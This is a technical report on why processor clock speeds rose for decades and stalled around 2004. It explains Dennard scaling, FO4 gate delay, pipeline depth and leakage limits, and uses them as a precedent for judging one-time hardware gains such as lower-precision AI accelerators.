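# The stall in processor clock speed as a precedent for one-time gains in computer hardware

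## What processor clock speed is and why it rose for decades

Clock speed, or clock frequency, is the number of cycles a processor runs per second, usually given in megahertz (MHz, millions) or gigahertz (GHz, billions). In November 1971 Intel released the first single-chip microprocessor, the 4004, with a clock speed of up to 740 kilohertz. By the end of 2004 it was selling a 3.8 GHz Pentium 4. Clock speed had risen about 5,000-fold in 33 years, doubling every two years and eight months on average. Growth then nearly stopped, although the industry's published roadmaps still included clock speeds of 10 to 30 GHz.

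The stall in clock speed is a useful precedent for judging whether another source of hardware gains is close to running out. One current candidate is the reduction in the number of bits AI accelerators use to store and multiply numbers, which has made them much faster. Clock speed rose for more than one reason, so using it as a precedent requires some knowledge of those reasons.

### Cycles, pipelines and gate delays

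A processor consists of transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, grouped into logic gates. Each gate computes a simple function, such as outputting a 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. Storage elements between groups of gates hold intermediate results. The clock is a signal that rises and falls at a steady rate. At every tick, the storage elements capture the output of the gates before them and pass it to the gates after them. The time between ticks, called a clock cycle, has to be long enough for the slowest group of gates to finish, or the storage elements will capture a wrong value.

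Designers can therefore shorten the cycle by making each gate faster or by putting fewer gates between one storage element and the next. Pipelines do the latter. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) compares a pipeline to an assembly line. The processor handles an instruction ("add these two numbers") in several steps, such as fetching it from memory, decoding it, doing the sum and storing the result. In a pipeline each step, or stage, takes one cycle, and a new instruction enters right behind the previous one, so many are in progress at once. Splitting every stage in two leaves about half as much logic in each, so the clock can run nearly twice as fast, although a single instruction takes no less time from end to end. Intel's 80386, from 1985, had two stages. The Prescott version of the Pentium 4 had more than 30, according to *CPU DB*, an article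 by Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues about a Stanford database of 790 processors.

Delays in nanoseconds fall with every new manufacturing process, so a short delay may reflect a better circuit design or just newer transistors. To compare designs across processes, Harris, Ho and colleagues (1997), in *The Fanout-of-4 Inverter Delay Metric*, proposed measuring delays in units of FO4. One FO4 is the time an inverter (the simplest gate, which turns a 1 into a 0 and the reverse) takes to drive four copies of itself. Harris and colleagues found that between a 1.2-micron process and a 0.35-micron one, the delay of ordinary "static" circuits, counted in FO4, changed by less than 11%. The delay of most "domino" circuits, which are faster but use more power, changed by less than 15%. FO4 is therefore steady enough for comparing pipelines that differ by factors of two or five.

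The number of FO4 delays that fit in one cycle is the logic depth per cycle, and it gives a short formula:

cycle time = logic depth × FO4 delay

Suppose the FO4 delay is 25 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) and the logic depth is 16. Each cycle then lasts 400 picoseconds, so the clock runs at 2.5 GHz. A new manufacturing process that cuts the FO4 delay to 17.5 picoseconds raises the clock speed of the same design to about 3.6 GHz. Keeping the old process but cutting the logic depth to 8 raises it to 5 GHz. A chip's clock speed alone does not show which of these changes raised it.

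A faster clock is also not the same thing as a faster processor. What a user notices, for a program that runs as a single stream of instructions, is

performance = clock frequency × IPC

where IPC is the average number of instructions the processor completes per cycle. The 4004 ran 60,000 instructions a second on a 740 kHz clock, so its IPC was about 0.08, or some twelve cycles for each instruction. A 3 GHz chip with an IPC of 0.9 is slower than a 2 GHz chip with an IPC of 1.5. The formula is exact, but its two factors pull on each other. Main memory has sped up only slowly, so when the clock doubles, a wait for data takes about twice as many cycles and IPC drops. Danowitz and colleagues handle this in their comparisons by assuming that a design with twice the clock also gets four times as much cache (fast memory on the chip itself), which roughly keeps the share of time lost to waiting the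 same.

### Power, and why shrinking was almost free

Every gate output behaves like a small bucket for electric charge. To produce a 1 the gate fills the bucket up to the supply voltage, and to produce a 0 it empties it again. Kogge (2011), in *Introduction to CMOS VLSI Design*, a set of lecture slides from Notre Dame, derives the power from this. Filling the bucket turns half of the energy drawn from the supply into heat straight away and stores the other half, which becomes heat when the bucket empties. One full up-and-down costs C × V², and so the chip's switching power is

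P = aCV²f

- P is the power in watts, all of which leaves the chip as heat.
- a is the activity factor, the average number of full up-and-downs a gate makes per clock cycle. It is usually far below 1.
- C is the capacitance, the size of the bucket, summed over the gates and the wires they drive.
- V is the supply voltage.
- f is the clock frequency.

The formula leaves out leakage, the current that flows through transistors that are switched off. Leakage was negligible for most of the decades in which clock speeds rose, but it later helped to end the rise. Because power depends on the square of the voltage V, lowering the voltage by 30% halves the power (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) with nothing else changed.

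Making a transistor shorter without changing anything else spoils it, because the voltage at which it turns on begins to drop. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues at IBM (1974) showed that designers can avoid this by dividing every voltage and every dimension, including the thickness of the insulating layer under the gate, by the same number, and multiplying the concentration of impurities in the silicon by that number. The electric field inside the transistor then stays the same, and the small transistor works like a scale model of the large one. The group built a transistor and a version one-fifth its size, and the measured curves of current against voltage nearly matched once the smaller one's currents and voltages were multiplied by five.

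The industry later settled on much smaller steps, shrinking transistors to 0.7 of their old dimensions every two or three years. It chose that ratio because 0.7 squared is about a half, so each step doubles the number of transistors that fit in the same area. *Design Challenges of Technology Scaling* (Borkar 1999), by the head of Intel's circuit research laboratory, works through one such step in detail.

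| Quantity | After one shrink (old value = 1) | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Length, width, insulator thickness | 0.7 | the shrink itself |
| Area per transistor | 0.49 | 0.7 × 0.7 |
| Capacitance | 0.7 | area 0.49 ÷ insulator thickness 0.7 |
| Supply voltage | 0.7 | lowered along with the dimensions |
| Gate delay | 0.7 | a smaller charge to move, through an unchanged resistance |
| Clock frequency | 1.43 | 1 ÷ 0.7 |
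| Power per transistor | 0.49 | capacitance 0.7 × voltage squared 0.49 × frequency 1.43 |
| Power density | 1 | power 0.49 ÷ area 0.49 |

The last row mattered most. Take a chip of 100 square millimetres that gives off 50 watts at 1 GHz. After one shrink, the same design covers 49 square millimetres, runs at 1.43 GHz and gives off 24.5 watts. The designer can then add a second copy, or use a more complex design with twice the transistors, which brings the chip back to about 98 square millimetres and 49 watts. The new chip has twice the circuitry and a 43% faster clock, but it gives off no more heat per square millimetre than before, so "the cooling problem is essentially unchanged," as Dennard and colleagues wrote.

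All of this depends on voltage falling along with the transistor's dimensions. If voltage stays the same while everything else shrinks and the clock still speeds up by 43%, each transistor uses as much power as before (0.7 × 1 × 1.43 = 1) in half the area, so power density doubles in a single generation.

Chipmakers never followed the rule exactly. Danowitz and colleagues found that processors stayed at 5 volts, then the standard for connecting chips, until roughly the 0.6-micron generation. After that, voltage fell only roughly in proportion to the square root of the dimensions, which by the same arithmetic raises power density by about 43% per generation. In their data, power density was more than 32 times higher in 2005 than on the 80386. Chipmakers could tolerate this increase for a long time because early processors ran so cool.

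### The clock's history, and when it stalled

The 80386 of 1985 ran at about one two-hundredth of the clock speed of a late Pentium 4. The first Pentium, in 1993, ran at up to 66 MHz. TU Wien's *CPU clock speed* lists the fastest chip Intel made in each manufacturing process. The Pentium II reached 300 MHz at 350 nanometres, the Pentium III of 1999 reached 600 MHz at 250 nanometres, and the Pentium 4 reached 2,000 MHz at 180 nanometres in 2001 and later 3,466 MHz at 130 nanometres. Prescott, the 90-nanometre Pentium 4, reached 3,800 MHz in late 2004, a gain of 10%, and its 65-nanometre successor was no faster.

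Those figures put the stall in 2004 or 2005, as do many accounts. In a slide titled "The World Changed in 2004", Kogge shows that clock speed per core in the ten fastest supercomputers levelled off or fell from then on, while the number of cores rose sharply. He explains that supply voltage stopped falling just as chips reached the limit of what their makers could cool. Intel also cancelled its next deeply pipelined processors in 2004. Mark Horowitz, one of the researchers behind the Stanford database, placed the power limit in the mid-2000s in a keynote that Lipsky (2014) reported in *ISSCC Keynote*.

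Danowitz, Horowitz and colleagues write that frequencies have stagnated since 2000, but date the "power wall" to roughly 2005. The earlier date is hard to reconcile with the fastest chips, since Intel's highest clock speed rose 90% between the 180- and 90-nanometre processes. They explain the stagnation by a return to shorter pipelines, which gave new chips a lower starting clock speed that took years to catch up with the old one. This accounts well for a flat stretch after Prescott, but not for one that began four years before it. The year 2000 is probably an approximate date for when the steep rise ended across many manufacturers.

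At the other end, *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law*, a February 2026 post on the blog The Shape of Code, says clock frequency stopped rising in 2007. The transistor's gate was redesigned with a new insulating material that year, and the post treats the two events together. There is some case for a late date in Intel's less deeply pipelined line, which replaced the Pentium 4 and was still getting higher clock speeds. TU Wien lists 2,266 MHz at 90 nanometres, 3,000 at 65 and 3,333 at 45. But those chips were catching up with the record clock speed, which had already stopped rising.

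The date of the stall also depends on whether one counts the first or the last chip made on each process. TU Wien counts the last and fastest, on the ground that a chip's launch speed has more to do with the market than with the technology. But Intel was still releasing faster 130-nanometre chips long after its 90-nanometre process had arrived. Those gains can be dated either to 2001, when the 130-nanometre process was introduced by Intel's usual timetable, or to 2004, when the chips were released. The fastest processor on sale stopped getting much faster in 2004 to 2005.

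### One-time and recurring levers

Some sources of performance, which this report calls one-time levers, can supply only a limited total gain. The switch to CMOS circuits in the 1980s is an example. Older gates drew power even while holding a value, whereas CMOS gates draw it almost entirely while changing their output, which even in a busy machine is around 1% of the time. The National Research Council puts the saving at a factor of more than 30 for the same computation. In the table above, cutting the power per transistor that much takes five successive shrinks. Once every gate on a chip is CMOS, the switch can provide no further saving.

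A recurring lever is a source of gain that each new manufacturing generation supplies again, for as long as its conditions hold. For example, shrinking transistors made gates 1.43 times as fast in each generation at constant power density, which compounds to about 6 times the original speed after five generations. The gains could continue only while voltage kept falling along with the dimensions.

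From the 500- to the 180-nanometre process, clock speeds roughly doubled with each generation, though smaller transistors alone account for an increase of only 43%. Borkar had noticed the same extra growth in Intel's processors and attributed it to faster circuit techniques and to designs with fewer gates in each cycle. The National Research Council reports that a cycle held 60 to 90 FO4 delays at the end of the 1980s and 12 to 25 in 2003–2004. Shortening the cycle in this way was a one-time gain, because each cycle must hold some minimum of useful work. But the gain was spread over about fifteen years, so on a chart of clock speeds it was hard to tell apart from the steady growth that came from smaller transistors.

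Borkar's 1999 article extended the trends of the time and projected that a processor would draw about 2,000 watts in 2010, up from 100 watts when he wrote, or roughly 10,000 watts if voltage stopped falling. This strongly suggested, before the stall, that some trend would have to break, but it didn't forecast which one or when. Roadmaps projecting speeds of 10 to 30 GHz had not yet been revised down.

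## Split the growth rate into its factors

Turning the cycle-time formula upside down gives the clock speed:

clock frequency = 1 / (FO4 delay × logic depth per cycle)

The two terms multiply, so their growth factors do too. Faster gates gave recurring gains and shorter cycles gave a one-time gain, so a forecaster needs to know how much of the past growth came from each.

### Intel's chips from 1992 to 2000

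In *Clock Rate versus IPC*, Agarwal, Hrishikesh and colleagues (2000) estimated the FO4 delay with a rule of thumb of 360 picoseconds per micron of gate length, which gives 90 picoseconds at 250 nanometres and 12.6 at 35. Dividing a chip's cycle time by the FO4 delay of its process gives its logic depth. They found that logic depth in Intel's processors fell from 53 FO4 in the 486DX2 of 1992 to 15 in the Pentium III of 2000.

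The last data needed to split the growth rate are the process sizes used to make each chip. *The Optimal Logic Depth Per Pipeline Stage is 6 to 8 FO4 Inverter Delays* (Hrishikesh, Jouppi and colleagues, 2002), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, gives 800 nanometres for Intel's 1992 chip and 180 nanometres for the one from 2000.

| | 486DX2 (1992) | Pentium III (2000) | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
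| Process | 800 nm | 180 nm | |
| FO4 delay, at 360 ps per micron | 288 ps | 65 ps | 4.4× |
| Logic depth | 53 FO4 | 15 FO4 | 3.5× |
| Cycle time (delay × depth) | 15,260 ps | 972 ps | 15.7× |
| Clock speed | 66 MHz | about 1 GHz | 15.7× |

Factors that multiply are easiest to compare as doublings. The clock doubled almost exactly four times in these eight years. Faster gates account for 2.15 of the doublings and reduced logic depth for 1.82, a split of 54% to 46%. In yearly terms, gates sped up by about 20% and reduced logic depth added another 17%, for a total of 41%. Agarwal and colleagues likewise put each factor at 15–20% a year. The same paper gives clock growth over the decade as 50% a year, but two factors of that size produce at most 44% (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44). Multiplying the factors together is a quick check on the total, and here it suggests that the 50% is imprecise or comes from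 a different set of chips.

The split also shows how much further designers could shorten the cycle. Agarwal and colleagues thought a cycle shorter than about eight FO4 might be impossible to build. Going from 15 FO4 to eight is a factor of 1.9, and at 17% a year designers would reach eight in four years, by 2004. After that, clock speed could grow only as fast as gate speed, which Agarwal and colleagues expected to grow 12–17% a year.

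The same rule of thumb puts the 3.8 GHz Prescott, Intel's fastest chip of late 2004, at 8.1 FO4. The close match is partly luck, because the rule puts the 3,466 MHz Pentium 4, made on the older 130-nanometre process, at 6.2 FO4, well below the supposed minimum. Either the minimum was lower than Agarwal and colleagues believed or the rule overstated Intel's gate delays. The second is more likely, for reasons that come up again below.

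### What the Stanford database adds

One company's chips at two dates provide too little data to split the growth rate into its factors reliably. Stanford's CPU DB covers 790 desktop, laptop and server processors from 17 manufacturers over about 40 years. It has fields for each chip's clock speed, supply voltage, power, die size, process, FO4 delay, pipeline stages, cache sizes and benchmark scores, though the data are less complete for older chips.

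Danowitz and colleagues wanted to compare designs from different decades as if they used the same manufacturing process. To estimate how fast an old chip would run on a newer process, they multiply its clock speed by the ratio of the old FO4 delay to the new one. A 100 MHz design from a process with an FO4 delay of 200 picoseconds would run at 500 MHz on a process with a delay of 40 picoseconds. Supply voltage affects the FO4 delay, so using a delay measured at the right voltage also accounts for voltage differences. They ignore wire delay, reasoning that designers usually give long wires their own pipeline stages, and they call this assumption slightly optimistic.

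Performance scores can't be compared directly, because the standard benchmark, SPEC, changed several times and the oldest chips have only instructions-per-second figures. For each pair of versions, Danowitz and colleagues averaged the ratio between the two scores across the machines that had both. They then used those averages to convert every score to the 2006 version.

To test the method, they checked it against Pollack's rule, Fred Pollack's observation that a design's performance grows roughly with the square root of its size, or its size to the power 0.5. In the normalised data, performance rose with chip area to the power 0.46 and with transistor count to the power 0.37. They count both as close agreement. The exponent for area is close to 0.5, but the one for transistor count is noticeably lower, and neither comparison tests the clock estimates directly.

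Danowitz and colleagues found that if designers had relied on gate speed alone, processors in 2012 would have run at only around 500 MHz. TU Wien lists Intel's 45-nanometre chips at 3,333 MHz, so reducing logic depth, the number of gate delays in each cycle, raised clock speed by a factor of nearly seven. Designers had gone even further at the peak, but by 2012 the industry had returned to shorter pipelines. Danowitz and colleagues' plot shows logic depth falling steeply until the early 2000s and then climbing back a little. Gate speed kept improving throughout, but a forecaster who saw only the flat clock speeds after 2004 could easily have concluded that transistors had stopped getting faster.

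Designers shortened the cycle by deepening pipelines and by finding faster circuits for adders, caches and the units that handle branches. Horowitz (2000), in *VLSI Scaling*, attributes the fall in gates per cycle to faster kinds of circuit, such as dynamic logic, and to better optimisation. All of these changes reduce the FO4 count, so the "logic depth" factor could be split further.

Danowitz and colleagues attribute nearly equal shares of the growth in overall performance to manufacturing and design, and find a hundredfold gain from design and software since the 80386. The hundredfold figure is what remains after removing the effect of faster gates, so it can include gains unrelated to processor design. For example, scores on Libquantum, a program in the SPEC suite, rose 18-fold on unchanged hardware because compilers (the software that translates programs into machine instructions) got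 better at one inner loop. Any split that measures one factor and infers the other can have the same problem.

### Why the published splits differ

Several engineers split the growth in clock frequency into its factors while clock speeds were still rising. In a 2001 conference talk, *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, Patrick Gelsinger of Intel reported that frequency had grown 50-fold in a decade, with about 13× from process technology and 4× from microarchitecture, the internal design of the processor. The *System Drivers* chapter of the 2001 International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, the industry's joint forecast, gives a historical doubling of clock frequency per generation, with 1.4× from faster devices and 1.4× from fewer logic stages per cycle. Horowitz had given the same split a year earlier. Hrishikesh and colleagues found that frequency rose about 60-fold over the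 twelve years to 2002, with 8× from technology and 7× from a fall in logic depth from 84 to 12 FO4 (fanout-of-four inverter delays).

| Split | Period | Faster gates | Less logic per cycle | Gates' share of the doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example from Agarwal and colleagues | 1992–2000, 800 to 180 nm | 4.4× | 3.5× | 54% |
| Hrishikesh and colleagues | 1990–2002, 1,000 to 130 nm | 8× | 7× | 52% |
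| ITRS and Horowitz | per generation | 1.4× | 1.4× | 50% |
| Gelsinger | the 1990s, 1,000 to 180 nm | 13× | 4× | 65% |

Gelsinger's figure is the outlier. He credits the process with a 13× gain, although it shrank only 5.6×, from 1,000 to 180 nanometres. Hrishikesh and colleagues credit a larger shrink, to 130 nanometres, with only 8×, because they use the 360-picosecond rule. That rule makes gate delay strictly proportional to gate length, so a process can't contribute more than its shrink.

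Supply voltage can explain most of the gap. Under Dennard scaling, dividing the voltage and every dimension by a factor S speeds up the clock by S, because each gate charges a capacitance S times smaller through the same resistance. If the voltage stays constant while the dimensions shrink, the transistor passes more current, so its resistance also falls by S and the clock speeds up by S × S. *Scaling*, a set of lecture slides on chip design, describes both cases. For Gelsinger's decade, the two cases give speedups of 5.6× and 31×.

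Real voltages fell, but more slowly than Dennard's rule requires. The ITRS gives a historical factor of 0.85 per generation, compared with Dennard's 0.7. This fits the finding by Danowitz and colleagues that voltage fell roughly with the square root of the dimensions, since the square root of 0.7 is 0.84. In the same model, a square-root fall gives a speedup of S to the power 1.5, or 13× for S = 5.6.

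The model matches Gelsinger's number more closely than its assumptions justify. It assumes that current rises with the square of the voltage, which overstates the rise for very short transistors. It also treats the fall in voltage as smooth, although chips stayed at 5 volts until about the 0.6-micron generation. Still, other evidence supports the result. Sprangle and Carmean, both engineers on Intel's Pentium processors, give an FO4 delay of about 25 picoseconds for a standard 180-nanometre process in *Increasing Processor Performance by Implementing Deeper Pipelines* (2002). If the rule of thumb was about right at 1,000 nanometres, where it gives 360 picoseconds, then gates became about 14 times as fast.

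About 5.6× of the 13× came from shrinking at constant power density, and that gain could be repeated on the same terms. The other 2.4× or so came from keeping the voltage above Dennard's rule, which made chips produce more heat, so repeating it depended on spare cooling capacity. The remaining 4× of the 50-fold rise in clock speed depended on how much logic designers could still remove. Counted in doublings, the recurring part was a little under half of the total rise. A forecaster who projected Gelsinger's process factor forward would have expected about 1.7× per generation from manufacturing alone, compared with 1.43× under Dennard scaling.

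The roadmap's even split also doesn't match its own example. The ITRS illustrates the 1.4× reduction in logic with a fall from 32 FO4 at 180 nanometres to 26 at 130, but 32 ÷ 26 is only 1.23. If those two numbers are representative, the one-time factor was already slowing in 2001, three years before the clock stalled.

### How the FO4 estimate changes the depth left

The ITRS puts a 180-nanometre processor at 32 FO4 per cycle, while Agarwal and colleagues put one at 15. Real World Tech's *Revisiting the FO4 Metric* calls the lower figure either an error or the product of a different method, because Intel designed the Pentium 4 to have much less logic per cycle than the Pentium III. If the Pentium III was at 15, the Pentium 4 would have to be near 8.

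The arithmetic behind the 15 is sound, but the gate delay differs. Three published values for the FO4 delay at 180 nanometres span a factor of more than three. *The Future of Wires* (Ho, Mai and Horowitz, 2001) gives 90 picoseconds for a hot chip with a low supply voltage, the worst case a designer has to allow for. The 360-picosecond rule, which describes typical conditions, gives 65 picoseconds.

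| FO4 delay at 180 nm | Pentium III at 1 GHz | Pentium 4 at 2 GHz |
|---|---|---|
| 90 ps (Ho and colleagues) | 11 FO4 | 5.6 FO4 |
| 65 ps (the 360 ps rule) | 15 FO4 | 7.7 FO4 |
| 25 ps (Sprangle and Carmean) | 40 FO4 | 20 FO4 |

The middle row reproduces the "near 8" that Real World Tech thought implausible. With the Intel delay in the bottom row, a Pentium 4 cycle is 20 FO4 long, or about 16 after subtracting the 90 picoseconds of overhead between stages. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Wires* (2005) also gives about 16 for the Pentium 4, and around 50 for the 80386 generation.

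If the FO4 delay is wrong by the same factor in every generation, the error cancels out of the split, which uses only ratios. The error still affects the estimate of how much reduction is left. Against a minimum of eight FO4 delays per cycle, the 2 GHz Pentium 4 had nothing left to remove by the 65-picosecond estimate and a factor of 2.5 left by the 25-picosecond one. The current depth and the minimum therefore have to be calculated with the same gate delay, taken at the same temperature and voltage.

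### Ways to get the split wrong

The most common mistake is to fit a single exponential to clock speed. Continuing the 41% annual growth of 1992–2000 for ten more years takes a 1 GHz chip to about 32 GHz. With the split, gate speed keeps growing at 20% a year and logic depth contributes its last factor of 1.9, which gives about 12 GHz. That is still more than three times too high, because supply voltage stopped falling and gate speed did not keep growing at 20% a year either. But the split removes more than half of the error using data available in 2000. Gelsinger had his own split when he predicted 20 to 30 GHz for 2010, yet his prediction roughly matches the combined trend.

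Extrapolating a single trend can also give too low a forecast. In 1989 Intel extrapolated 20 years of data and projected a clock speed of over 250 MHz for the year 2000, about a sixth of the 1.5 GHz that the first Pentium 4 chips reached. Clock growth had flattened in the mid-1980s but picked up after the industry moved to CMOS. Designers then began to shorten the cycle much faster than before. Neither change was visible in the 20-year average.

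The mistake of crediting design gains to manufacturing is harder to spot, because new designs and new processes tend to arrive together. The clock speed of Intel's fastest chip rose by a factor of 3.3 in one manufacturing step, from 600 MHz at 250 nanometres to 2,000 MHz at 180. Smaller transistors alone account for a factor of about 1.4. Most of the remaining factor of 2.4 came from the Pentium 4, which had a 20-stage pipeline, twice as deep as the previous design's (Intel, 2001). The cleanest test is to compare two designs on the same process. At 180 nanometres, the Pentium III reached about 1 GHz and the Pentium 4 reached 2 GHz, and little of that difference can come from smaller transistors.

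This mistake affected transistor design. According to the ITRS, people had read past clock trends as requirements for how fast future transistors must switch. In effect, they were asking transistor engineers to supply the half of the growth that had come from circuit designers. Meeting those requirements meant extremely thin insulating layers and transistors that leaked heavily when off. Processors that used such transistors and kept the old design habits would have exceeded the power limits of their packages more than 20-fold by the end of the roadmap.

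Clock speed can also mislead. The Pentium 4 ran its arithmetic units at twice the frequency of the rest of the core, so a 1.5 GHz chip also contained circuits running at 3 GHz, and a chart could use either number. Danowitz and colleagues point out that a laptop chip runs over a range of frequencies and voltages rather than at one advertised speed, and their database has separate fields for nominal, turbo (a temporary boost) and low-power frequencies. By 2012, chips often reached their peak frequency only when the other cores were idle. If a chip has a nominal speed of 3 GHz and a turbo speed of 3.6 GHz, dividing the turbo cycle time by an FO4 delay measured at the normal voltage gives 17% less logic per cycle than using the nominal cycle time, although the circuits are identical.

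## Find the physical limit of each factor

Splitting the growth rate shows how much each factor contributed in the past, but a forecast also needs an estimate of how much further each can go. Clock speed depended on a falling supply voltage, how much heat a chip could shed, and how little logic a cycle could hold. All three have limits, and in the early 2000s chipmakers were much closer to some of them than to others.

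### Why voltage could not keep falling

A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate passes the threshold voltage. Below the threshold, a small current called subthreshold leakage still flows, because heat gives a few electrons enough energy to cross the barrier that the gate controls. Raising the barrier by kT/q cuts the number that cross by a factor of about 2.7, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and q is the charge of an electron. At room temperature kT/q is about 26 millivolts, and cutting the number tenfold takes 2.3 times as much, or about 60 millivolts.

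Iwai (2009), in *Roadmap for 22 nm and beyond*, gives the formula for real transistors, where S is the change in gate voltage that changes the current tenfold:

S = 2.3 × (kT/q) × (Cox + CD + Cit) / Cox

- Cox is the capacitance of the insulator under the gate.
- CD is the capacitance of the silicon layer beneath the channel.
- Cit is the capacitance of charge trapped where the insulator meets the silicon.

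Only part of any change in gate voltage moves the barrier. The insulator absorbs the rest, and the fraction at the end accounts for this loss. The fraction can't fall below 1, so S can't fall below about 60 millivolts at room temperature, or about 70 millivolts in a chip running at 80°C. A fraction of 1.5 gives 90 millivolts at room temperature. Shrinking the transistor changes neither the temperature nor, under Dennard's rule, the ratio of the capacitances.

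The next table shows the leakage of a switched-off transistor as a share of the current it carries at its threshold.

| Threshold voltage | Leakage at 60 mV per tenfold change | Leakage at 90 mV per tenfold change |
|---|---|---|
| 300 mV | 1/100,000 | 1/2,150 |
| 200 mV | 1/2,150 | 1/170 |
| 100 mV | 1/46 | 1/13 |

Lowering the threshold by 100 millivolts multiplies leakage by 46 in the middle column (10 to the power 100/60) and by 13 in the right-hand column (10 to the power 100/90). The transistor with the 60-millivolt slope is still better because it leaks less at every threshold. In Iwai's example, cutting the threshold from 300 to 100 millivolts at the ideal slope raises leakage more than 2,000-fold.

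Figures for manufactured chips suggest slopes at the worse end of the range. Kim, Austin and colleagues (2003), in *Leakage Current*, estimate that 100 millivolts changes leakage by a factor of about 10. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues (2005), in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, calculate that cutting leakage a hundredfold takes roughly 160 millivolts, or 80 for each factor of ten.

Dennard and colleagues had already described the problem in 1974. They found the same subthreshold slope in the small transistor as in one five times its size, and listed the subthreshold region as one where the characteristics fail to scale. They considered lowering the temperature by the same factor as the dimensions. A single 0.7 shrink would then require cooling a chip from room temperature to about −63°C. But electrons move more easily in cold silicon, which would break the scaling rule for current,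 and they concluded that designers of room-temperature chips must "accept the fact that the subthreshold behavior does not scale as desired." Their main worry was dynamic memory, which stores each bit as a charge that leakage drains away.

The claim in Semiconductor Engineering's *Dennard's Law* that the original paper ignored leakage is therefore only half right. The paper's text covers leakage, but its table of scaling results, where the famous constant power density appears, leaves it out.

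The caveat mattered little for 25 years because thresholds started so high. The large transistor in the 1974 paper had a threshold of about 2 volts. At 90 millivolts per tenfold change in current, its subthreshold leakage was 22 factors of ten below the threshold current, a far larger gap than any circuit needs. Dividing the threshold by five, to 0.4 volts, leaves 4.4 factors of ten. Dennard and colleagues preferred a design with a 0.9-volt threshold, partly so that memory cells would turn off properly. Kim and colleagues report typical thresholds of 450 millivolts in 180-nanometre processes and 350 in 130-nanometre ones. Each voltage reduction used up part of a fixed reserve, although the gain had looked like a recurring one.

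Total power barely rises until such a reserve is almost used up. Suppose a chip has 50 watts of switching power and 0.05 watts of leakage, and its threshold is lowered in steps of 100 millivolts, each of which multiplies leakage by 10. Total power goes from 50.05 watts to 50.5, then 55, then 100. The first two steps together add about 10% to the chip's heat, and the third nearly doubles it. The gain in speed from each step is also small. Kim and colleagues say that raising the threshold by 100 millivolts slows switching by about 15%, so lowering it by as much cuts switching time by only about 13%.

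### What happens to the supply voltage

Designers could in principle leave the threshold alone and lower only the supply voltage. Kim and colleagues give the cost of doing so:

clock frequency ∝ (V − Vth)^1.3 / V

V is the supply voltage and Vth is the threshold voltage. With a supply of 1.3 volts and a threshold of 0.35 volts, cutting the supply by 30% lowers the clock speed by about 28%. That nearly cancels the 43% gain from one shrink (1.43 × 0.72 = 1.03). The loss grows as the supply approaches the threshold, and the formula gives a clock speed of zero when the two are equal.

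Horowitz and colleagues found that from the half-micron generation on, supply voltage was roughly 10 volts per micron of feature size, which gives 1.3 volts at 130 nanometres. At that generation the decline slowed or stopped, and in high-performance processors it slowed a generation earlier. At the earlier rate, supply voltage would have fallen to 0.22 volts by 22 nanometres, below the threshold voltage of the 130-nanometre transistors. According to Iwai, the 2008 update of the ITRS projected that it would stay above 0.9 volts for another ten years. Switching energy is proportional to the square of voltage, so each switch at 0.9 volts uses about 17 times as much energy as it would at 0.22 volts.

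Horowitz and colleagues describe the end of the voltage decline as both a barrier and a choice by designers. Raising the supply voltage or lowering the threshold voltage makes a circuit faster but uses more energy. The most efficient design for a given speed is the one where a small further gain in speed would take the same extra energy by either method. At that point leakage is about 30% of switching power. Their calculation for a 90-nanometre inverter at 80°C shows how tightly this condition constrains the threshold.

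| Supply voltage | Best threshold voltage | Energy cost of a little more speed (relative) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 V | 321 mV | 0.03 |
| 0.70 V | 189 mV | 0.19 |
| 0.85 V | 183 mV | 0.76 |
| 1.00 V | 182 mV | 1.88 |

Between supply voltages of 0.7 and 1 volt, the best threshold voltage moves by only 7 millivolts, while the energy needed for extra speed rises nearly tenfold. The 30% figure is only a rough guide, because letting leakage range from 20% to 100% of switching power changes total energy by less than 10%. A chip with leakage well above 30% is therefore not necessarily badly designed.

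Data from a real processor give a similar ratio. Naffziger's *High Performance Processors in a Power Limited World*, a set of AMD slides from 2006, lists one chip's power at six settings, from about 95 watts at 2,600 MHz and 1.40 volts down to about 32 watts at 1,000 MHz and 1.10 volts. If all of that were switching power, which is proportional to voltage squared times frequency, it would have fallen to about 23 watts. If the rest is leakage that varies in proportion to voltage, the two end points imply about 78 watts of switching power and 17 watts of leakage at full speed, so leakage was about 22% of switching power. The same split predicts the power at the four settings in between to within 8%. The wattages are rounded, so the estimate is rough, but it suggests that AMD's designers had already let leakage rise most of the way to its useful limit.

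Manufacturing variation makes the limit tighter. Suppose half the transistors on a chip have thresholds 50 millivolts too low and the other half 50 millivolts too high. The average threshold is right, but if leakage changes tenfold for every 80 millivolts, the first half leaks 4.2 times as much as intended and the second half 0.24 times as much, so the chip leaks 2.2 times as much as planned. Naffziger shows that chips of one design can differ by 25% in top speed and by more than a factor of three in leakage.

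### The gate insulator

Under Dennard's rule, the insulating layer beneath the gate thins in proportion to the transistor's other dimensions. Dennard and colleagues needed a layer 20 nanometres thick for a one-micron transistor. At the same proportion, a 65-nanometre transistor needs an insulator 1.3 nanometres thick, only a few layers of atoms. Electrons can pass through an insulator this thin by quantum tunnelling, and the resulting current flows whether the transistor is on or off.

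The insulator also had to withstand a stronger electric field. By Iwai's totals, gate length and insulator thickness shrank 100-fold from 1970 to 2000 while supply voltage fell only 10-fold, so the field across the insulator rose about tenfold.

A thicker insulator would reduce tunnelling, but the gate would lose control of the channel, which is the problem Dennard's rule exists to prevent. Refrigerating the chip reduces subthreshold leakage but not tunnelling. Kim and colleagues wrote in 2003 that the two kinds of leakage together were approaching switching power, and they expected subthreshold leakage alone to exceed it below 65 nanometres. They were more optimistic about tunnelling, because new insulating materials might solve that problem by 2010.

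Dennard and colleagues had also foreseen that very thin insulators would be hard to manufacture, and they changed the doping of the silicon so that their one-micron transistor could use a thicker, 35-nanometre layer.

### Power density at constant voltage

Once voltage stops falling, the arithmetic of shrinking changes. Each 0.7 shrink still multiplies capacitance by 0.7 and area by 0.49, so

change in power density = 0.7 × (change in voltage)² × (change in clock) / 0.49

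The formula assumes that the same share of transistors switches in each cycle, and it leaves out leakage.

| Voltage per generation | Clock per generation | Power density after one generation | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
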